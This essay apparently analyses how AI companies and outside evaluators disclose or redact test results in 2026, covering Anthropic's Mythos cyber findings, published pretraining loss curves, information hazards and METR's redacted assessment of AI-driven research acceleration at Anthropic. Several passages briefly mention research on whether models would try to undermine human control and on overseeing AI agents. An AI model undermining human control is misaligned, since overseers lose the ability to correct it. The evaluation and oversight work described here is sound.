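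By November, the open-source figures looked worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities on Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed, 15 more than in September. Many of the findings were unconfirmed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) notes that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports and rejected 19.

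Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products don't appear on the dashboard. Restricted access probably helped most where an organisation could repair its own code, and much less where Anthropic had to send reports to volunteers.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and it doubts the danger for that reason. The figure is hard to interpret, because attacks would also be rare if defenders had learned of the flaws first.

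Organisations that never got access to Mythos could also act on the published results, for example by installing updates faster. According to *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), the April disclosure led many businesses to act immediately, though progress was uneven.

### What outsiders could confirm

Security experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Three days later, the research institute Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

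Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure the ability to write exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch concluded that the jump in exploit writing was real, though its size is uncertain.

The review also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. They had looked at tests of an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. Several older benchmarks were also so easy that they could not distinguish the models. Neither a compute figure nor the name "Mythos Preview" would have cleared up the confusion.

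Epoch couldn't confirm a comparable jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

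Schneier may therefore have been right to doubt the claim about finding flaws, even though Anthropic was right about exploits. Anthropic's own tests provide a little evidence on finding flaws. It ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, roughly twice as many as Opus 4.6, and took full control of ten programs, which Opus never did. But one run of Mythos may cost more than one run of Opus, and the test is not public. Having both models search the same code on the same budget would provide stronger evidence, and Anthropic could publish the counts without revealing how it trained either model.

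### Evidence and verdicts

Epoch could separate the two claims because developers and testers had published scores, not only the conclusion that Mythos was dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the evaluator METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, makes a general case for this kind of openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra's concern is the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

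Cotra thinks it is too early for outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, as many people want, because the claims are too vague to verify and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish much more evidence, and outside investigators to share as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust an investigator not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

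Disclosure could help companies learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so researchers read other companies' system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring. Cotra finds that these documents are seldom detailed enough for a company to reproduce a safety practice, which it must do to know whether the practice works on its own models.

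Cotra is asking here for more than test results, because a report that lets a competitor reproduce a technique also discloses the method. Kolt and colleagues recognised in 2024 that information about safety often overlaps with information about how a developer built its model. They proposed that developers should receive safety information from others only if they shared their own, and that training details should go only to governments. Cotra replies that people have tried private sharing between companies and found it very difficult.

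Publishing test results would also let outside scientists take part. A catastrophe would hurt them as much as anyone, but they have much less to gain than company staff from faster development, so they might weigh safety against speed differently.

Outsiders may also need more than a verdict because they have different thresholds for acting. A flag from the imperfect test raises the probability that the model is capable to 67%. That is enough for the agency, which would spend 10 on preparing, to act. An organisation that would have to spend 50 should wait, because preparing is worthwhile for it only if the probability is above 71% (50/70). A developer that publishes only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" has in effect chosen one threshold for everyone. Publishing the evidence, including how often the test is wrong, lets readers apply their own.

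Cotra's remaining argument is that when evaluators publish their methods and evidence, other scientists can criticise their work. If evaluators visit a company and report only a general judgement, nobody else can tell whether the investigation was thorough, and the company could hire evaluators who are friendly to it.

She accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies will require some redactions. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report, for instance, but did not publish its prompts or code.

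### When a confidential briefing is enough

Some uses of test results don't require publication. A bank doesn't need a public report to start checking its systems, and publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of large banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada met with the country's major banks that Friday.

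A briefing is useful for this purpose because it is quick, can include details that would be dangerous to publish, and reaches people who can act on them. It works best when the government already knows who needs the information and the recipients trust the government enough to act without seeing all the evidence.

The Treasury meeting also had drawbacks. Ovais Rehman Shah, in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, notes that the heads of only five banks attended and that the meeting produced no written record. If one of these banks is attacked, its directors may have to show in court that they responded properly to a warning that nobody wrote down. The banks also had no way to check the grounds for the warning. Shah proposes that regulators give attendees a confidential written summary, which each bank's board would have to consider.

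A summary would solve the problem for the banks at the meeting, but it would not help a small bank, a water company or a hospital that wasn't invited, or let the public judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. Anthropic published its results on the same day as the meeting, so it's impossible to tell from this case how well a confidential briefing alone would have worked.

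## Which results could help a rival or an attacker?

Publishing a test result can help a competitor catch up or help someone who wants to hurt people. Anthropic's policy allows the company to cut material from a risk report for either reason, but information that causes one of these harms often doesn't cause the other. For example, competitors would like to know how much computing power went into a model, but a terrorist has no use for that figure. A terrorist could use a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, though it won't help another company build a better model.

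### What competitors can infer

A surprising result can persuade competitors to start a project they had doubted would work, and they can sometimes estimate what it cost. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by one of its models, which had fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) still gave a cost estimate. Each result had taken about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They reasoned that this was too little to pay for the swarms of 10,000 AI agents OpenAI had used before. Competitors therefore learned that such results were affordable and didn't need a swarm, though they still had to work out how to train the model.

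Readers can also learn about models that a company hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the capability of Anthropic's models over time, giving some of them labels such as "Model 2" instead of names. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay noticed that two of these had the same dates as public models, and took them to be different versions of the same pre-trained models. dprkay also guessed that another belonged to the Mythos family, based on its timing and high score. These guesses may be wrong, but a competitor with good contacts in the industry could make better ones.

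### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss is among the results closest to an AI company's core business. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80. A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale (e raised to the power of the loss).

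OpenAI had tracked this loss figure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the record since GPT-3.5 on 22 November 2026. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that tracking the loss is key to understanding progress, because most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text.

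OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

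*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

A competitor could learn from OpenAI's chart of its models' losses which line of work was producing gains. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came almost entirely from the stages of training after pretraining. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A company that had put most of its money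 into the later stages would have a reason to reconsider pretraining. The chart also included an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so competitors could see that OpenAI had a stronger model.

It is much harder to tell from the curve how OpenAI did it. Loss often follows a formula like this one:

L = E + A / C^α

Here C is effective compute, or computing power multiplied by how efficiently the training uses it. E is a loss that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If α were 0.05, reducing the part of the loss above E by 10% would take about eight times as much effective compute (0.9^(−1/0.05) ≈ 8.2). A developer could reach the same loss with either eight times the computing power, or twice the computing power and methods four times as efficient.

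Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on it. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to leave compute out, because a competitor with both figures could estimate how much OpenAI's methods had improved. A competitor might still guess the compute from OpenAI's chip purchases, but it would also need to know the floor. Pachocki himself names the unknown floor as a difficulty, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

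Even a good estimate of efficiency wouldn't be enough to identify the technique behind it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public data and public model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A competitor can't tell from OpenAI's curve how much of the improvement came from each.

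Some of what the curve suggests was also already public. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden improvement fits what people in the field knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March, as two years of research coming together. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large training run of three or four months, but doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened. If competitors already believed it, OpenAI's publication mostly confirmed what they thought.

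Competitors reading the curve also face some doubt about what it measures. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. He also says that OpenAI acknowledges it had little test data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have since offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend when two broader measures of capability didn't. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

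### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Because Anthropic also measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not the losses themselves (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026), and neither curve shows which company is ahead.

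Kaplan doubts that loss is a good enough measure of capability, and supports this with scores from Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage gives these examples for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but it scored below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning after pretraining. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140.

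Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide separate evidence. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models at a fixed perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' private models.

Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. He didn't say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out. Kaplan has three objections to a limit on loss:

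- It would overlook improvements from reinforcement learning.
- A company could change its score by altering how it trains a model or formats the test.
- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which could be more dangerous.

Larsen and colleagues also think companies could game the measure. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably have a poor loss on ordinary text.

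These objections to using loss as a limit don't justify keeping it secret. If anything, the same weaknesses make the figure less useful to competitors, who can't tell from it how well the later stages of training went.

### Why publish something so sensitive?

OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to publish their losses, but that doesn't mean they could publish almost any test score without helping competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that shared safety measures were more urgent. Under the Seoul pledge, companies are meant to do this kind of weighing.

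The two companies also had their own reasons to publish. They wanted to agree on ways to pace AI development, and it is hard to ask other companies for figures while keeping your own secret. A steep improvement is also good advertising. They published only the result and left out the data, computing power and methods that would show how to achieve it.

One company's disclosure can also make it easier for another to follow. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected, without inside information, that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained the company's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic cut the figures in early November, when it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and published its curve a month later, after OpenAI had published first, with Kaplan writing that he was "responding in kind".

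Anthropic has also published more than test results. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Charnock and colleagues had thought competitors might react to figures on computing power, so Anthropic evidently accepts some of this risk. It's too early to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has lost anything by publishing.

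### Could disclosure speed up a race?

Competitors may react to a result even if they learn nothing technical from it. A company that learns it is further behind than it thought may cut its safety testing to catch up, and a government may spend more on its own country's AI companies. Such news travels fast, and within a day of Pachocki's post, Chinese readers could find the figures in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), under a warning that humanity didn't have much time left.

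OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is most concerned about an AI arms race, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). He believes the companies want to slow down, but that a company that does so alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that Altman and Brockman said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

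The effect of a disclosure depends on what competitors believed before. Suppose a company is considering skipping a six-week safety test and believes its main competitor is three months ahead. A result showing that the competitor is nine months ahead might persuade the company to skip the test, but a result showing that the competitor is two months behind would show that it had time to do the test properly. Secrecy wouldn't reassure the company in either case, because it would still hear rumours.

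Companies also can't slow down together at an agreed level of capability unless each can find out what level the others have reached. Disclosure might therefore start a race or help end one, and I know of no measurement of which effect is larger.

### Information hazards

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. In its March 2025 brief on biological tests, the Frontier Model Forum also worries about attention hazards, which arise when a report makes people aware of a way to misuse AI. Even without instructions, a report that a model is good at something dangerous may lead someone to try it, much as a surprising score may lead a competitor to start a project.

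The harm from helping an attacker can last much longer than a competitive loss. A test score becomes less useful to competitors as other companies match it, and a software flaw stops mattering once people have installed the fix. But nobody can take back dangerous biological knowledge after it has spread, so there is more reason to be cautious about publishing it.

The Forum sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. It would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change with the result.

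| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The research question and field, an outline of the methods, the participants' expertise, the models tested\*, example tasks\*, the method of analysis\*, the main findings\*, results on public benchmarks, and the study's limitations |
| Restricted | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other AI developers | Full descriptions of the threat\*, detailed test methods, detailed interpretation of the results\*, and how testers drew out the model's best performance\* |
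| Private | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, and private datasets |

Publishing the name of a tested model is normally harmless and helps other researchers repeat the test. But if the test shows that the model is easy to misuse, publishing its name helps attackers choose which model to use. The Forum's advice is less clear when such a model is already public. In one place, it favours naming the model so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. In another, it advises against revealing which model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risks.

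A developer might also disclose a specific weakness to a wider audience after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Some of the Forum's experts want developers to publish more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the evidence to check such a claim, and attackers gain little from learning what a model can't do. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may instead publish little more than the overall level of risk.

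A drawback of this approach is that readers can draw conclusions from missing details. If 10% of results are dangerous, and a developer publishes the details of 90% of its harmless results but only 20% of its dangerous ones, then a result with missing details has a 47% chance of being dangerous (0.08 out of 0.17), up from 10%. A developer could partly avoid this by publishing the same short summary whatever the result.

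The two harms call for withholding results from different people. The restricted tier's trusted recipients include other AI developers, which makes sense for preventing misuse because a competitor's safety team may need to defend against the same attack. A company worried about its competitive position would want to exclude those developers. The danger of misuse may therefore justify keeping a result from the public, but it seldom justifies keeping it from a competitor's safety staff.

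### From safest to most revealing

The table ranks results from least to most harmful to disclose, based on the greater of two harms, helping a rival or helping an attacker. The safest results to disclose come from tests that outsiders run on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind, done for METR. The order is a judgement, and an unusually surprising or dangerous result would belong further down the table.

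| | Result | What a competitor gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders' tests of a public model | Almost nothing it couldn't measure itself | Little, unless the test exposes a weakness |
| 2 | A developer's benchmark scores at release | Very little, for the same reason | Little |
| 3 | Evidence that a model is below a threshold | Some idea of the developer's limits | A reason to look elsewhere |
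| 4 | A finding that a public model has crossed a threshold | Proof that the ability is achievable | A reason to try the model |
| 5 | A loss curve without computing power | A sign of whether pretraining is paying off | Almost nothing |
| 6 | Scores for an unreleased model | Evidence that it exists and may launch soon | Little, without access to the model |
| 7 | Scores or losses with computing power or costs | An estimate of how efficient the developer's methods are | Almost nothing |
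| 8 | Detailed evidence of how AI speeds up research | Ideas for its own research, and clues to the developer's plans | Little |
| 9 | Full descriptions of a threat, or unfixed weaknesses | Little | Direct help |

Publishing a loss curve helps competitors more than publishing a threshold finding, because they can test a public model's abilities themselves but can't measure its loss on the developer's private code. Detailed evidence about research speed helps them even more. To show convincingly that AI is speeding up its research, a company may have to list the tasks AI now does and the time each one saves, and a competitor could use that list to decide what to automate next.

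## What is lost when companies can redact outside evaluators' reports?

A company that considers its evidence too sensitive to publish can show it to outsiders and let them publish a judgement. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to work with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Both companies kept the right to redact confidential material from what the evaluators write.

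METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what the public loses through such redactions. It concerns AI R&D acceleration, which is how much AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of it. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Bargaining over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

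The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. Two ideas under discussion were to have company employees watch the evaluators work and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second would protect secrets but would presumably also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies.

Anthropic announced its terms two days after the Reuters story. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

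Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training among the things the company can't publish. Anthropic wants evaluators to see such information and then share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

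Evaluators used to have weaker rights than these. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit the text. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

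Yet the companies seem to have cut little under the old terms. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who did not change any of their conclusions while the company checked it. In the pilot study, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else that was important to its conclusions. (A veto can also work without anyone using it, if authors write more gently because they know it exists.)

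The subject of a report may therefore matter more than the contract. An evaluator can often say whether a model misbehaves without revealing how the company does its research, but it is much harder to explain why the research has sped up without revealing that.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

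Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced its October terms, and METR says the company could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had better access than it expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on records and on what people told it.

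Anthropic also had some control over what METR investigated, and a company that can narrow an investigation has less need to redact the result. Bot Mutiny reports that the two had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know about it.

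METR took no payment from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

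### About twice as fast

Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to messier work.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. The table shows METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them. The last column converts each estimate into the number of months Anthropic would have needed, at the old rate, to make the progress it now makes in a year.

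| Estimate | Speed compared with the old rate | Months of old progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 24 |

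METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This is looser than a confidence interval and reflects METR's judgement of all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted.

The confidence interval in the table covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose, for example, that one model solves 50% of a benchmark, the next 70% and the one after that 90%. Progress was steady if the tasks get harder in even steps, but it sped up if the last tasks are much harder than the rest. METR tried different assumptions about difficulty, and most fit the data about equally well.

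METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The best models also already solve most of the tasks in Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

Anthropic did let METR publish index scores for models the company hadn't released. Mowshowitz points out that with scores for only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. The scores for the newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely.

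The result surprised some well-informed people. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. They learned something important from METR's conclusion even without the missing evidence.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, and that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. By that estimate, if the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI.

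The public evidence for the 80% is thin. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the speedup.

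Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for believing that AI caused most of the increase. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Even so, Cotra argues that researchers might be about ten times faster when the company is only twice as fast. Suppose again that computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the speed of progress then means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still brings only a threefold gain, better methods have to bring the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the methods have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra's own figure is between two and three times as fast.

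Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of labour if computing power follows its previous trend. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, a company would need four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, which is close to the 12 from the polls.

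Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the agreement with the polls could be a coincidence. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, or how fast the methods are improving. These are directly relevant to the first step of the calculation, where outsiders have to make an assumption.

### What METR could not show

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR couldn't describe key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below pairs these with what METR could publish on the same questions. The pairing is approximate because one piece of evidence may relate to several questions.

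| Question | What readers can see | What METR saw but could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Index scores, including scores for unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Are the training methods improving faster? | METR's conclusion that growth in training compute is not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Is AI the reason? | The 80% estimate, remarks from staff and the informal polls | METR's reasons for crediting AI |
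| Will the acceleration continue? | METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts |

Anthropic's choices broadly fit the distinction between results and methods. The company let METR publish scores for models that nobody outside could test, and it cut material that might show competitors where the gains came from. A competitor that knew what was limiting Anthropic's progress could spend money on the same problem before encountering it.

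Readers also lose more from the redactions because the evidence was unclear. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. An outside statistician or economist might notice something in such evidence that both teams had missed, whereas outside readers would add little if the data pointed plainly in one direction.

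A reader who relies only on the published evidence may also end up further from the truth than one who accepts METR's judgement. The public figures are compatible with a speedup of 1.1 or 1.4, but most of the people who saw everything settled on about 2. If they are right, a sceptic who believes only what can be checked will tend to underestimate the speedup. Cotra wanted published evidence to let readers form their own views, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

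### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company can also leave out a good deal through its choice of words. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

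Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic could have written the same public sentence if the figure had been 1.2. At 1.2, the company would make a little over 14 months of its old progress in a year. At 1.97, it would make about 23.6 months, nearly double its old pace. The sentence was true, and Anthropic had doubts about its estimate. But it could have told the public that the estimate was just under two, and that the true figure might already be above two, without revealing anything about its methods to competitors.

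The wording mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on a doubling in the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

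By November, people had drawn different conclusions about whether Anthropic had met its threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it.

Both could be reasonable readings, because the threshold and METR's estimate use different baselines. As Cotra describes the policy, the threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR compared current progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, for instance, a speedup of 1.9 on METR's measure would be only about 1.6 on Anthropic's (1.9 ÷ 1.2). The redacted measures might help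 settle this.

Anthropic's commitment to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies only past the threshold. METR reviewed the section anyway, which is how the public learned of the difference between the two versions.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December.

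White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic therefore would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

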